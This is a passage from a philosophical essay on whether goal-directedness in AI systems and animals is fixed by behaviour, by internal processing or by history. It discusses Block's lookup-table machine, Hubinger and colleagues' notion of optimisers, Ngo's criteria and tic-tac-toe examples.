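Fixing the environment matters because the average depends on which situations a system gets into. MacDermott and colleagues warn that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if their first actions differ and lead them to different situations. The choice of variables matters too. If the utility function may depend on the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. Shah found much the same problem with utility functions over histories. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat a score as the evidence that a particular set of variables provides about goal-directedness, and note that a low score may only mean that the wrong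 variables were chosen.

They also think that looking inside a system could help identify the right variables, and they plan to try utility functions that take a neural network's hidden states as input. Such a score might differ between two systems with the same policy, so it would no longer be purely behavioural.

For Orseau and colleagues, the same record of inputs and actions always gives the same probability if the observer is the same. Suppose a mouse has gone to the cheese ten times in a row, five times on each side. The possible goals are getting the cheese and avoiding it, and the observer treats every error rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Their formulas give *M*_g = 1/11.

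*M*_d depends on how the observer describes devices. If a device is a rule that sets how often to go left or right for each position of the cheese, then *M*_d = 1/6 × 1/6 = 1/36, and the probability that the mouse is an agent is 36/47, or about 0.77. If a device is instead a rule that sets how often to move towards the smell of cheese, then *M*_d = 1/11 and the probability is one half, and it would stay there however many more times the mouse found the cheese.

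The mouse and its policy are the same in both calculations, so the answer also depends on the observer's assumptions. This is why Orseau and colleagues call their definition relative. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They find problems both with observing behaviour and with looking for goals inside a model, so their criticism may also apply to a structural account.

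McGregor and colleagues add a theorem that makes the observer's assumptions still more important. They prove that every deterministic policy is the only optimal one for some combination of a goal and a belief about the environment that an observer could attribute to the system. For instance, the system might believe that any other action would permanently destroy its chance of success. They say this challenges approaches like that of Orseau and colleagues, because behaviour that is optimal for some goal is not special.

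An observer can respond by giving contrived goals very little weight, and Orseau and colleagues suggest weighting descriptions by their simplicity. McGregor and colleagues also doubt that contrived beliefs would often usefully explain a real agent, but their framework has no way to rank explanations.

### Three explanations of the same policy

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show that a policy reveals little about what a system wants. They divide an agent into a reward function *R*, which gives a value to each action in each situation, and a *planner* *p*, which turns a reward function into a policy. A pair (*p*, *R*) is compatible with an observed policy π if *p*(*R*) = π. They assume the observer already knows the whole policy and the environment, so more data can't help.

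Suppose a mouse always moves towards the cheese. At least three pairs are compatible with its policy:

| Mouse | Value of moving towards the cheese | Value of moving away | How it chooses | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, with reward *R* | 1 | 0 | takes the higher value | moves towards |
| Anti-rational, with reward −*R* | −1 | 0 | takes the lower value | moves towards |
| Indifferent, with reward 0 | 0 | 0 | moves towards the cheese whatever the values | moves towards |

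Three mice can all take the cheese and still differ in what they want. The first wants the cheese and gets it. The second wants to avoid the cheese but always chooses wrongly, and the third doesn't care. Any reward function is compatible with any policy, because one can pair it with a planner that ignores rewards and outputs that policy.

Preferring the simplest explanation gives little reason to reject the anti-rational mouse, even though it seems absurd. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Adding a couple of minus signs to a program for the rational mouse turns it into one for the anti-rational mouse, so their lengths are nearly equal. The indifferent mouse's program needs little more than the policy itself, and no other compatible pair can be much shorter, because any such pair contains enough information to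 reproduce the policy. These results assume a reasonable programming language, since a language could be designed to express any chosen explanation in a single character.

### The degree of goal-directedness and the identity of the goal

A reader of Shimi's post cited this result to argue that behaviour alone lets us assign any goal to any system unless we make strong assumptions. Shimi replied that his approach does make strong assumptions, because it includes taking the intentional stance. He also proposed discounting trivial goals, such as the goal of reaching any state at all, which every system achieves. He admitted that two goals might still meet his criteria equally well, and that he didn't know how to choose between them.

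Such a tie leaves it unclear which goal a system has, but not necessarily how goal-directed it is. MacDermott and colleagues prove that multiplying a utility function by any nonzero number leaves their goal-directedness score unchanged, so the cheese-seeking mouse scores 0.69 both for wanting the cheese and for wanting to avoid it. Orseau and colleagues' measure has the same symmetry in this example. A cheese-lover and a cheese-hater, each with an unknown error rate, both give the ten successes a probability of 1/11.

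The indifferent mouse is a bigger problem for this view, because it suggests that something with no goal at all could have the same policy. The maximum entropy measure rules this out by assumption, since the only mouse in its family that doesn't care about the cheese moves at random. A mouse that moves towards cheese by pure reflex still gets the maximum score. Orseau and colleagues do allow for reflexes, by including devices, which is why the probability that the mouse is an agent could stay at one half in the calculation with smells.

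Whether the result undermines the degree of goal-directedness therefore depends on what the three explanations describe. On the behavioural account, they all describe the same thing, and no further fact about the mouse makes one of them true, so a measure can include the assumptions it needs and give the policy a single score. On the structural account, they may describe three different mechanisms, one of which has no goal, and even the complete policy would not reveal which one the mouse has.

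The behavioural account has a more serious problem with telling which goal a system has. To predict the mouse, we don't need to know whether it loves cheese or hates it, because it will go to the cheese in either case. But somebody who wants to *help* the mouse should bring cheese if the mouse loves it and take it away if the mouse hates it. This supports the commenter who told Shimi that the concept of goal-directedness matters most for working out what humans want. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a helper with no assumptions about a person's rationality can't rule out a loss at least half as large as the worst possible one, whatever it does. They point out that people still often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational, and infer that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observing behaviour.

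## The view that internal processing settles it

Three mice that always take the cheese may choose their direction in different ways, and on the structural account, their goals are to be found in how they choose. But anyone examining the inside of a mouse or a program still has to know what to look for.

On one version of this view, the processing that matters is search. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call a system an *optimiser* if it searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score highly on an objective it explicitly represents internally. They say that whether a system is an optimiser depends on the algorithm it runs, not on its inputs and outputs. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but its designer did all the searching. They therefore distinguish a system's purpose,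 which is what it was optimised to do, from its goal, which is what the system itself optimises for. The cap has only a purpose, and they think the same is generally true of neural networks that classify images.

By this definition, the tic-tac-toe planner is an optimiser, because it searches through possible games and contains the scores 1, 0 and −1. The list-reading player is like the bottle cap, because somebody used a search to make it but it does no searching itself.

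Hubinger and colleagues also define a system's *behavioural objective* as the goal that a perfect method of inferring goals from behaviour would recover. Even a brick arguably has one, which is to behave like that brick. This is Shah's all-purpose utility function again. Since the planner and the list-reader act alike, they have the same behavioural objective, but only the planner uses an objective to choose its moves.

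Shah had already considered defining goal-directedness by search and found it neither necessary nor sufficient. Hubinger and colleagues admit in a footnote that they don't know whether a system needs search to have a coherent objective, or whether search is enough. It is also hard to say what "explicitly represented" means. One can point to the line of code that contains the planner's scores, but it is much less clear what would count in a neural network with billions of weights.

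### Six abilities, or a goal that comes apart

Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, proposed six abilities in place of a single test:

- self-awareness, or understanding that it is itself part of the world
- planning
- consequentialism, or judging plans by their outcomes
- scale, or letting large or distant effects influence present choices
- coherence, or working as a whole towards the same goal for a reasonable time
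- flexibility, or adapting plans as circumstances change

A system can lack some of these and still count as a goal-directed agent if it does well on most of them. Ngo thought, for instance, that people are less goal-directed because they often consider only things they have seen others do.

In *AGI safety from first principles*, Richard Ngo examined why AI systems might gain too much power over humans. Most of the debate had been about systems that pursue power as a means to some other goal. He thought Dennett's intentional stance was not enough here, because it works only if we already know roughly which goals a system is likely to have, and we are still trying to find that out when we study an unfamiliar neural network.

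The tic-tac-toe planner does moderately well on this list. It plans, judges plans by their outcomes and works consistently towards winning, but it doesn't represent itself as part of the world and considers nothing beyond the end of the game. The list-reader does worse because it doesn't plan. Flexibility is harder to judge, but if it only means adapting one's behaviour, the two players are equally flexible, because they respond equally well to a surprising move. By Ngo's criteria, the planner is therefore more goal-directed than the list-reader, but the two aren't at opposite ends of a scale.

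In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness*, Xu calls an agent *mechanistically* goal-directed if one can separate it into a goal and an optimisation process that pursues the goal. The goal should be fairly compact, and the process should work in a broad range of environments. The planner fits this definition well because its scores are separate from its search, whereas the list has no separate part that one could call its goal.

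Xu keeps the behavioural notion alongside the mechanistic one and compares them to two kinds of honesty. People are behaviourally honest if they tend to tell the truth, and mechanistically honest if they value telling it.

### A machine that guesses

Xu's main analogy uses the finite automata from the discussion of identical behaviour, where the example was a machine that checks whether the third symbol from the end of a string is 1. In general, checking the *k*-th symbol from the end is difficult because the machine has no advance information about when the string will end.

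A nondeterministic automaton can solve this by guessing. It starts in a waiting state. Whenever it reads a 1, it can either keep waiting or guess that this 1 is the *k*-th symbol from the end. After guessing, it moves along one state for each further symbol, and the guess is correct if the string ends just as it reaches the last state. This takes one waiting state and *k* counting states, or *k* + 1 in all. With *k* = 3 and the string 0101, guessing at the earlier 1 succeeds because two more symbols follow it. The automaton accepts a string if any sequence of guesses succeeds, so it never misses a string that it should accept.

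A deterministic automaton can't guess, so it has to remember the last *k* symbols. There are 2^*k* possible combinations, and it needs a state for each. (It can begin as if it had just read *k* zeros.)

No smaller deterministic automaton will work. Suppose again that *k* = 3, and that an automaton is in the same state after reading 110 as after reading 100. It would also be in the same state after one more 0, so it would have to accept both 1100 and 1000 or reject both. But it should accept 1100 and reject 1000. The same argument works for any two different strings of length *k*, if one adds enough symbols to move a position where they differ to the *k*-th from the end.

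| *k* | Nondeterministic states | Deterministic states |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 8 |
| 10 | 11 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 21 | 1,048,576 |

Both automata in each row accept the same strings, so Xu concludes that nondeterminism is not strictly a fact about a machine's inputs and outputs. He calls a machine behaviourally nondeterministic if a nondeterministic automaton gives the simpler description of its behaviour, and mechanistically nondeterministic if its internal transitions are nondeterministic. The machine with 1,024 states is behaviourally nondeterministic but mechanistically deterministic. Similarly, "it tries to win" is a short description of how the list-reading player behaves, though nothing in its mechanism corresponds to trying.

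Shimi liked the analogy but doubted that a nondeterministic mechanism makes sense. A physical machine either follows a fixed rule or uses chance. Chance would not work here, because a machine that tossed a coin before each bet would reject many strings that it should accept.

However, a machine can follow every possible guess at once. For *k* = 10, such a machine could have eleven lamps, one for each state of the guessing automaton. After each symbol, it lights every lamp whose state some sequence of guesses could have reached. The waiting lamp is always on, and the other ten can each be on or off, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. Someone who describes the machine lamp by lamp will find the guessing automaton's eleven states, while someone who describes it by the whole pattern of lamps will find a deterministic automaton with 1,024 states. Both descriptions are correct, so Shimi is right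 that nobody could discover nondeterminism by opening the machine unless they had already chosen how to describe what they found.

The analogy has another limitation. Mathematicians introduced the term "nondeterministic automaton" to name a kind of mechanism rather than a pattern of behaviour. "Goal-directed" came into the language without any such agreement, and Shimi and Ngo were arguing about whether it refers to a mechanism.

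### How closely to look

If "internal structure" means source code, as it did for Shimi, he is surely right that it can't define goal-directedness. Somebody could write the planner in both Python and C, and the two programs might not share a single line. It would be absurd to call one more goal-directed for that reason.

But Ngo had never suggested doing so. His more abstract descriptions, such as "it searches through possible games", apply to a program in any language. So they did not disagree about source code, and both wanted to keep talking about beliefs and goals.

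They still disagreed about whether such talk has to be true of what happens inside the system. Shimi thought behaviour was enough. Ngo thought it would be hard to tell AlphaGo from its value network by watching them play, but that knowing which one searches would help predict their moves on new boards. The planner and the list-reader also differ at Ngo's level of description, because only one of them searches. So clearing up the misunderstanding settles the case of the Python and C programs, but not that of the planner and the list-reader.

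Claims at this level can turn out to be false, as biologists found with *Portia* spiders. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, reports experiments showing that these spiders follow a simple rule of thumb when they hunt, choosing their direction at each moment by whether they can see horizontal lines. Their behaviour looks like planning because they make long detours around obstacles, often losing sight of their prey on the way, and seem to survey the ground before they set off.

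A planner that stores each move it works out, and looks the move up when the same board comes up again, is a harder case. It searches on every new board, so once it has encountered all 4,520 unfinished boards, it never searches again. It has chosen the same moves throughout, but on Hubinger and colleagues' definition it seems to have changed from an optimiser into a list-reader, even though the search code is still there. A supporter of the structural account could consistently say that it became less goal-directed as it stored more moves, but this means that goal-directedness can decline to nothing without any change in what the system would do.

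Psychologists make a similar distinction between goal-directed action and habit. Okasha describes two criteria from Anthony Dickinson, who works on animal learning. Suppose a rat has learned to press a lever for food, and an experimenter then uses conditioning to make the food unattractive. If the rat still presses the lever, it is acting from habit. A goal-directed animal should also be able to learn when the food starts to depend on a different action, though Okasha finds this second requirement too strict. Both tests change what the rat experiences, and a habitual rat and a goal-directed one respond differently to the same history of inputs, so they have different policies. Dickinson's experiments can distinguish those rats, but not two rats that would respond identically to every history of inputs.

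### Where the system came from

Some philosophers think that whether a system has goals depends on how it came about, so its present behaviour and structure are not enough to settle the question. Patrick Butlin, writing in the Croatian Journal of Philosophy (2022), defends a version of this view for machine learning. In *supervised learning*, a system receives the correct answer after each attempt and adjusts itself to come closer next time. In *reinforcement learning*, it receives only a numerical reward, and its actions affect which situations it meets next. To do well, it must learn to take actions that bring no immediate reward but make later rewards possible. Butlin holds that a system is an agent with goals only if its behaviour comes from a learning process that is sensitive to whether actions are useful in this way.

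Suppose a program learns tic-tac-toe by playing, using a simple form of *Q-learning*, one of the methods Butlin discusses. It receives a reward of 1 for each win. For every move on every board, it keeps an estimate, starting at 0, of the reward the move will eventually bring. After making a move, it adds any reward received to the highest estimate for any move on the next board, then shifts the estimate for the move it made halfway towards that total. Its first win raises the estimate for the winning move from 0 to 0.5. The next time it reaches the board where it made that move, the estimate for the move that led there rises from 0 to 0.25, although that move earned no reward itself. In this way, earlier moves get credit for the wins they lead to.

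Suppose somebody stops the learning and keeps only the best move for each board in a lookup table. If every entry matches the planner's move, the table will be physically identical to one copied from the planner. On Butlin's account the two tables still differ, because a system that has stopped learning is an agent if its behaviour came from the right kind of process, but a system that only learned to copy an agent's actions is not. He also denies that planning with a model supplied by a programmer is enough for agency, because it involves no learning.

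| Player | Searches before moving | Learned from rewards | Hubinger and colleagues | Butlin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | yes | no | optimiser | not an agent |
| Table copied from the planner | no | no | not an optimiser | not an agent |
| Table learned by playing | no | yes | not an optimiser | agent |

The disagreement is partly about words, because Butlin wants to explain what makes an agent's activity count as succeeding or failing, and says he is not describing what it is to have a goal in mind, or to act from a goal instead of from habit. A glacier can't move wrongly, but a heart can beat badly, because natural selection favoured hearts for what their beating does. Butlin thinks a history of learning can set a standard for a whole system in a similar way. He therefore accepts that a perfect replica of an adult human, formed by chance in a swamp, would not immediately be an agent.

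The two identical tables show why that is hard to accept. They will make the same moves in every future game and respond the same way to any tampering. If one has a goal and the other doesn't, knowing which one does will never help anyone predict or control them. Each table's history explains why it has the entries it has, and might matter for judging whether an entry is a mistake, but Shimi and Ngo had other uses for the concept in mind.

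In some biological cases, the present goal of a behaviour seems to differ from what it was selected for. Freshwater plankton swim up and down each day as the light changes. The philosopher Larry Wright argued that the goal of this behaviour is to keep the light around them steady, which experimenters can check with artificial lamps. But Okasha thinks natural selection probably favoured it for something associated with light, such as avoiding predators. If so, we learn the behaviour's function from its history of selection and its goal from how the plankton respond to a lamp.

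The biologist Ernst Mayr held that a process is goal-directed if it has an endpoint and an evolved program guides it there, so his view relies on both history and inner structure. The philosopher Ernest Nagel objected that nobody can see this program, so people must be recognising goal-directed processes by their behaviour, and he looked for a behavioural definition. Okasha replies that Nagel was confusing how we can tell that something is goal-directed with what makes it so.

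Okasha doubts that genes amount to a program, because what they do depends heavily on their surroundings. He would keep a different part of Mayr's idea, that goal-directed systems may have an inner state that represents the goal and helps to produce the behaviour. This would explain why we count people as pursuing goals even when they behave erratically, give up or change their minds. It may not cover everything biologists have called goal-directed, such as a tadpole turning into a frog. If no such inner feature is found, he thinks we should conclude that these processes have little in common except that they strike us as purposeful.

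### A disposition and its basis

Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, discusses a tradition that treats goal-directedness as a "here-and-now" property of a system. On this approach, a system that came about by accident could still have a goal. The designer's intentions are not enough to settle the goal, since a weapon might home in on innocent people against its designer's wishes. Goal-directedness depends on whether the system can reach an outcome from different starting points and compensate for disturbances along the way.

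Some systems never reach their goals, so we have to consider what they *would* do. A cat is crouching at a mousehole, and no mouse appears. We might say that the cat has the goal of catching a mouse if it would catch one that came out. But suppose the cat's owner would offer it salmon, which it prefers, the moment a mouse appeared. The cat would then ignore the mouse, even though it had been waiting for one. Philosophers have found many similar counterexamples to definitions of *dispositions*, such as fragility, in terms of what would happen in a particular case. One repair is to require that the cat's relevant inner properties, the *causal base* of the disposition, stay the same while the mouse appears.

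The salmon is not much of a problem for someone who defines goal-directedness by the complete policy, because the policy also covers what the cat does when there is a mouse and no salmon. Tugby's example of a bird of prey is more troublesome. The bird tries to kill but systematically misses, so it only wounds its prey and always behaves as if wounding were its goal. Like the mouse that hates cheese and always chooses wrongly, it has a goal that its policy does not reveal.

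Tugby explores the idea that goal-directedness might be a real power of a system. This power would explain the facts about what the system would do, rather than consist of them, and behaviour would be only a symptom of it.

It doesn't follow that the planner and the list-reader differ in goal-directedness. A wine glass and a biscuit are both fragile, although they are made of different materials. Likewise, a search and a list could each give a player the same ability to win at tic-tac-toe. Both players can win from many positions, and both adjust to their opponent's moves.

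Someone who denies that the list-reader has this power might compare it to David Lewis's styrofoam dish, which is not fragile but would break if struck, because a man who hates the noise would come and tear it apart. But the man breaks the dish, whereas the list-reader makes its moves without help. The objector would have to argue that the credit belongs to whoever made the list, as Ned Block does for the programmers of his conversational machine. That requires a further argument about processing, which Tugby's view of goal-directedness as a power does not supply.

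### Whether anyone can measure it

Rajcic and Søgaard begin their case against objective measurement with a mouse in a maze that has no cheese. Every path is equally good for getting cheese, so a mouse that wants cheese looks the same as one that is wandering. This objection is fair against a test in that one maze, but weaker against a definition that uses the complete policy, which includes what the mouse would do if there were cheese in the maze.

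They also ask how finely to describe a goal. Does the mouse want this piece of cheese, or would any piece do? Does a tennis player want to win, or to win by a certain margin? Rajcic and Søgaard think there is no practical way to settle such questions in general. For the tic-tac-toe planner, however, one can settle at least one of them. Here crosses are to move:

```
– O –
– – O
X X –
```

A cross on square 9 wins immediately. A cross on square 1 wins a turn later, because crosses could then complete a line on either 4 or 9 and noughts can block only one of them. Both moves get the same score, so the planner chooses the lower-numbered square, 1. Its goal is to win, but not to win quickly. Either the scores in its code or its choice on this board would show this. The question has an answer, though it would be far harder to find for a real mouse.

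Rajcic and Søgaard's main objection to looking inside is that systems can pursue the same goal through radically different mechanisms. They tested this by training up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two classification tasks. They then trained further classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. These classifiers did no better than chance, and they concluded that networks do not directly encode their goals.

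The experiment doesn't support so broad a conclusion. On Hubinger and colleagues' definition, a network that only sorts data points has a purpose but no goal, so there was no goal to find. The weights must also contain information about the task, because they determine how the network responds. Comparing each network's performance on examples from both tasks would reveal its task, unless the same dividing line worked for both. The result shows that classifiers of this kind can't easily identify a task from raw weights. This is a warning to anyone who defines goal-directedness at the level of weights. Ngo's descriptions are more abstract and allow for different mechanisms, just as "it searches through possible games" is true of the planner in both Python and C.

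Rajcic and Søgaard's point about surroundings is harder to answer. A mouse might be searching for cheese but be aware only that it wants something yellow. We could not then tell from its inner state alone that its goal is cheese. The example casts doubt on whether structure can always determine *which* goal a system has. It gives no reason to treat the planner and the list-reader either alike or differently, because they play the same game in the same surroundings.

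Rajcic and Søgaard infer from these difficulties that measuring goal-directedness shows only how well a system fits the model someone uses to describe it. They acknowledge that failing to measure something is not evidence that it is absent. Okasha's reply to Nagel also applies here, since a thing can be goal-directed whether or not anyone has a reliable way to tell. Rajcic and Søgaard don't object to researchers using such measures as practical tools, as long as they make their assumptions clear. They suggest observing how systems behave in realistic simulations, which would give the same results for the planner and the list-reader.

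## Ned Block's lookup-table machine

The best-known argument that processing matters is Ned Block's, which is about intelligence. Philosophers only later applied it to beliefs and desires. Block was arguing against the behaviourist view that being intelligent consists in behaving, or being able to behave, in a certain way. By "intelligence" he meant having thought or reason at all, not how clever someone is.

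### The definition he repaired first

The definition came from Alan Turing's 1950 test. A judge exchanges typed messages with a machine in one room and a person in another for a fixed time, such as an hour. The machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. One could define intelligence as passing this test, but then an intelligent machine that failed because of some irrelevant fault would be unintelligent by definition. Block therefore improved the definition before arguing against it.

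Block began by removing the judge from the Turing test, because judges might reject an intelligent machine for its odd style and are easy to fool. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program of about two hundred lines that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately. Instead of relying on a judge, Block required the machine to give *sensible* replies to anything that anyone might type. He doubted that behaviourists could define "sensible" without circularity, but granted for the sake of argument that they could.

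He also required only the capacity to reply sensibly, not the disposition to do so. The resulting definition of intelligence is the capacity to produce sensible replies to any sequence of remarks.

This version avoids the usual objections to behaviourism. Hilary Putnam had imagined people who feel pain but have no tendency to show it, and we can also imagine people who show every sign of pain without feeling any. Being in pain therefore can't consist in behaving as if one were. But perfectly pretending to be intelligent seems to require intelligence. Block tried to describe a machine that could do it without being intelligent.

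### The store of sensible strings

People type at a limited speed, and there are only so many strings of letters they can type, so there is a finite number of conversations that two people could type in an hour. Block imagines a large and clever team listing all those in which at least one party's contributions are sensible. He calls these conversations *sensible strings*. To make them convincing, the team might give the replies that his Aunt Bertha would give. A simple machine then uses the list as follows:

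1. The judge types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds every stored conversation that begins with A, picks one at random, and types its second sentence, B.
3. The judge types another sentence, C.
4. The machine finds every stored conversation that begins with A, B, C, picks one at random, and types its fourth sentence.

The machine continues this way until the hour is up. Block also describes a smaller version that stores a branching tree, with one reply to each thing the judge might say at each point. This version is closer to the tic-tac-toe table because it always gives the same reply to the same conversation.

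If the team has done its job, the machine can reply sensibly to anything, and so the definition counts it as intelligent. Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, that is because one of the programmers thought of the pun and put it on the list. His argument against the definition is short:

1. If the definition is correct, anything with the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks is intelligent.
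2. The machine has that capacity.
3. The machine is not intelligent.
4. So the definition is not correct.

Psychologism implies that an intelligent system and an unintelligent one could behave *exactly* alike. Block admits that he hasn't quite shown this, since his programmers only had to make the replies sensible. He then supposes that the programmers use a theory of Aunt Bertha's psychology to work out exactly what she would say. The machine would then give the same replies as she would in every possible conversation, so if only she is intelligent, the difference must lie in how they produce their replies.

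He also extends the example beyond typing. He imagines a Martian whose eyes work like film cameras and send its brain a series of pictures made of black and white dots. Each picture has a fixed number of dots, so the Martian could see only finitely many sequences of pictures in a given time. Programmers could in principle list these sequences, as they could for its other senses, and store a movement for each one. The result would be a robot that acts as intelligently as a person in every situation. Philosophers usually call such a machine Blockhead. Pautz and Stoljar credit the name to Frank Jackson in *Introduction*, their survey of Block's work.

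### The Martians who think differently

Block makes intelligence depend on processing, but he can still attribute it to things that don't work as humans do. He illustrates this with another story about Martians. We meet them, learn their languages, trade with them and enjoy their films, and find that they behave just as humans do. Psychologists from both planets then discover that human and Martian minds work very differently.

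Block compares the difference to a choice between two designs for a machine that draws conclusions from English sentences. One design stores the sentences in English and applies its rules of inference to them directly. The other first translates them into an artificial language that makes their logical form obvious. Translating takes extra work but allows simpler rules. He thinks it would be crude chauvinism to conclude from such a difference that the Martians are not intelligent.

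Similarly, a second tic-tac-toe planner could stop examining a move as soon as it is clear that the move can't beat the best one found so far. It would look at fewer boards than the original planner and still choose the same square every time. Supporters of the structural account can call both planners equally goal-directed, because both search for a way to win.

Psychologism, then, only requires that at least one way of producing sensible behaviour is not intelligent. Block says his machine's processing lacks the necessary "richness", which may have to do with general principles of learning and problem-solving. He admits he can't say much more about it, but doesn't think he has to. If someone proposed a definition of life on which paper clips were alive, we could reject it without having a better one. Similarly, the list-reader could be a counterexample to the behavioural account of goal-directedness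 even if nobody knew whether goals require search, Ngo's six abilities, or something else.

### Objections and replies

One objection is that Block has given "intelligent" a new meaning. He replies with a story about Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once, with Black against the first and White against the second. Jones waits for the first grandmaster's move and plays it against the second, then plays the second's reply against the first, and so on. His moves are brilliant, but anyone who learned about his method would stop treating them as evidence of his intelligence. So the ordinary concept of intelligence already allows impressive behaviour to be misleading.

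The same story applies to goals. On each board, Jones makes the moves of someone trying to win. But the two games are really one game, so he will either win one and lose the other or draw both. He may only want to impress the spectators.

Another objection is that the list would be impossibly long, with more conversations than there are particles in the universe. Block says his argument requires only that the machine be *logically* possible, even if the laws of nature rule it out. Logical possibility is enough, he argues, because behaviourists were analysing the concept of intelligence. If intelligence is just the capacity to reply sensibly, then nothing could have that capacity without being intelligent, even in a universe with different physics.

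A behaviourist might answer that the definition is more like a law of psychology, or an assumption that could prove useful in future theories. Block replies that nobody has given a reason to expect it to be useful. He also imagines a universe where matter is infinitely divisible, so the tapes could fit inside a human head. Its physics might differ from ours while human psychology stayed the same, so the supposed law would be false there. He suggests that our own universe might also allow such a machine, but his main reply doesn't depend on that.

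The machine also works only if the length of the test is fixed in advance. Block points out that people have limits too, since nobody could pass a test that lasted five hundred years. He accepts that people might be able to go on indefinitely if they had unlimited memory and never died or lost interest. But saying what would happen under those conditions requires distinguishing the mechanisms that process language from those responsible for memory and motivation, and a behaviourist can't define intelligence in terms of such mechanisms.

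Dennett suggested requiring the system to reply sensibly without a search that grows exponentially with the length of the task. Block answered that this restricts how the system finds its replies, and therefore its processing, so it already concedes psychologism. He also described a machine that might meet the requirement. It predicts what you would type by calculating the movements of every particle in your body, and can keep going by solving the same equations repeatedly. He thought this machine would not be intelligent either, but gave only part of the argument and warned that intuitions about such cases are easy to manipulate. William Lycan had pointed out that someone shrunk to the size of a molecule and placed inside a human brain would see only molecules bouncing about, and might wrongly conclude that no experience was occurring there.

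The particle machine is a less convincing example for goals than for intelligence. To predict a move you would make after considering several others, it has to calculate the brain events that constitute your considering them. Something with the structure of planning therefore occurs in the calculation, whether or not we attribute it to the machine. This fits Ngo's suspicion that, apart from lookup tables, systems with identical behaviour would need essentially the same cognition.

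### From intelligence to goals

Pautz and Stoljar think Blockhead refutes any theory on which two subjects with the same behavioural dispositions must be psychologically identical. They count Dennett's theory of belief and desire among these, and it is close to the view of goals that Shimi defended. But one can deny that a machine thinks without denying that it has goals, so the argument needs restating to apply to goals.

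Suppose that Aunt Bertha wants her nephew to visit at Christmas. If he says that he has to work, she suggests the following weekend. If he changes the subject, she lets him talk for a while and then comes back to it. A tree that matches her completely will do the same. Yet all that happens while the machine is running is that it matches the conversation so far to a stored one and types the next line. Nothing in it represents the nephew arriving at the door, and it doesn't weigh one way of persuading him against another. The argument about goals would then go like this:

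1. Aunt Bertha has the goal of getting her nephew to visit.
2. The machine would reply exactly as she would to anything he might type.
3. While it is running, the machine represents no outcomes, compares no options and evaluates nothing.
4. A system that does none of these things has no goal.
5. So Aunt Bertha and the machine differ in their goals, although they behave identically.

The fourth premise is the doubtful one. *Portia* spiders hunt by a simple rule of thumb, but most people would still say that a hunting spider is after its prey, and they can say so without believing that it thinks about the prey or considers other routes. So the machine might still have a goal even if it has no more intelligence than a toaster. The intuition that it has no intelligence can also be disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the Turing test says this is not obvious, because Blockhead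 does process information, and this together with its behaviour might justify ascribing some intelligence to it.

Block's wider views suggest a better defence of the premise. Pautz and Stoljar describe another of his thought experiments, in which the people of China control an artificial body by radio and pass signals to one another so that the whole system works like a person's mind for an hour. Block doubts that this system would have conscious experiences but thinks it would have beliefs and desires, because its internal states are related in the right way to each other and to the world.

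On this kind of view, a desire is a state that leads to different actions when it combines with different beliefs. Aunt Bertha's wish for a visit helps explain thousands of possible replies. If she learned that her nephew had broken his leg, the same wish would lead her to suggest that somebody drive him. The machine would also suggest this, but its replies are separate entries on the tape, and no single state contributes to all of them. This is a reason to deny that the machine has her goal, and it doesn't depend on how stupid looking things up seems. But someone who thinks a spider following a rule of thumb is pursuing prey may not accept that every goal has to be a desire of this kind.

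### Whose goal it would be

If the goal isn't the machine's, it need not belong to the programmers who filled the table either. The cleverness in the replies is theirs, since whoever wrote a pun had to be clever enough to think of it. But they could write Aunt Bertha's pleas for a visit without caring whether her nephew came, just as a novelist can write persuasive lines for a schemer without sharing the scheme. They only wanted the machine to pass a test. The goal that best predicts the replies is that of Aunt Bertha, who may never have existed.

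The planner also got its goal from a person, the programmer who chose the scores for winning, drawing and losing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people's biology and genes limit what they can do, somewhat as a program limits a computer. Block accepts that a machine can owe its intelligence to its designers and still have intelligence of its own, if they gave it ways of learning and solving problems. If we apply this to goals, whether a system uses a goal matters more than who supplied it, and the planner uses its scores every time it moves.

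Block compares his machine to a two-way radio, which may also give sensible replies because an intelligent person is speaking at the other end. But that person has to hear the question, whereas nothing the judge types reaches the machine's programmers. If the nephew makes an excuse over the radio, his distant aunt thinks of an answer, but if he makes it to the machine, any adjustment during the conversation takes place in the machine. So if having a goal means compensating for disturbances, as in the tradition Tugby discusses, there is a stronger case that the machine has a goal than that the radio does.

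The table might have no author. In a footnote, Block says that a machine produced by a cosmic accident would be just as unintelligent, because its processing would be just as simple. An accidental copy of the Aunt Bertha machine would still press the nephew to visit. If the machine doesn't have that goal, nobody does, even though its replies all tend towards a visit.

### Actors who write every conversation in advance

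McDermott thinks it matters a great deal how the table was made. He imagines an actor who pretends to be Aunt Bertha and types replies to the judge. This would plainly be cheating, because the judge is talking to a person. He then imagines enough actors to record a reply to each possible remark before the judge makes it. The machine plays the right recording, and the actors prepare for the next remark. The judge is still talking to people, with a short delay. The actors could then stay two remarks ahead, then three, until they had recorded the whole tree before the conversation began.

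McDermott sees no point in this series at which the judge stops communicating with the actors. He concludes that a table written by people only passes on what is in their minds, so it shouldn't be allowed to take the Turing test. Block could agree that the intelligence is the actors' and still point out that the finished table can reply without them. The rule against such tables also excludes them because of who wrote them rather than how they behave. It may be a reasonable entry requirement for a test, but it does not help someone who thinks a system's complete policy settles whether it is intelligent or has a goal.

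### The table as an optimised mind

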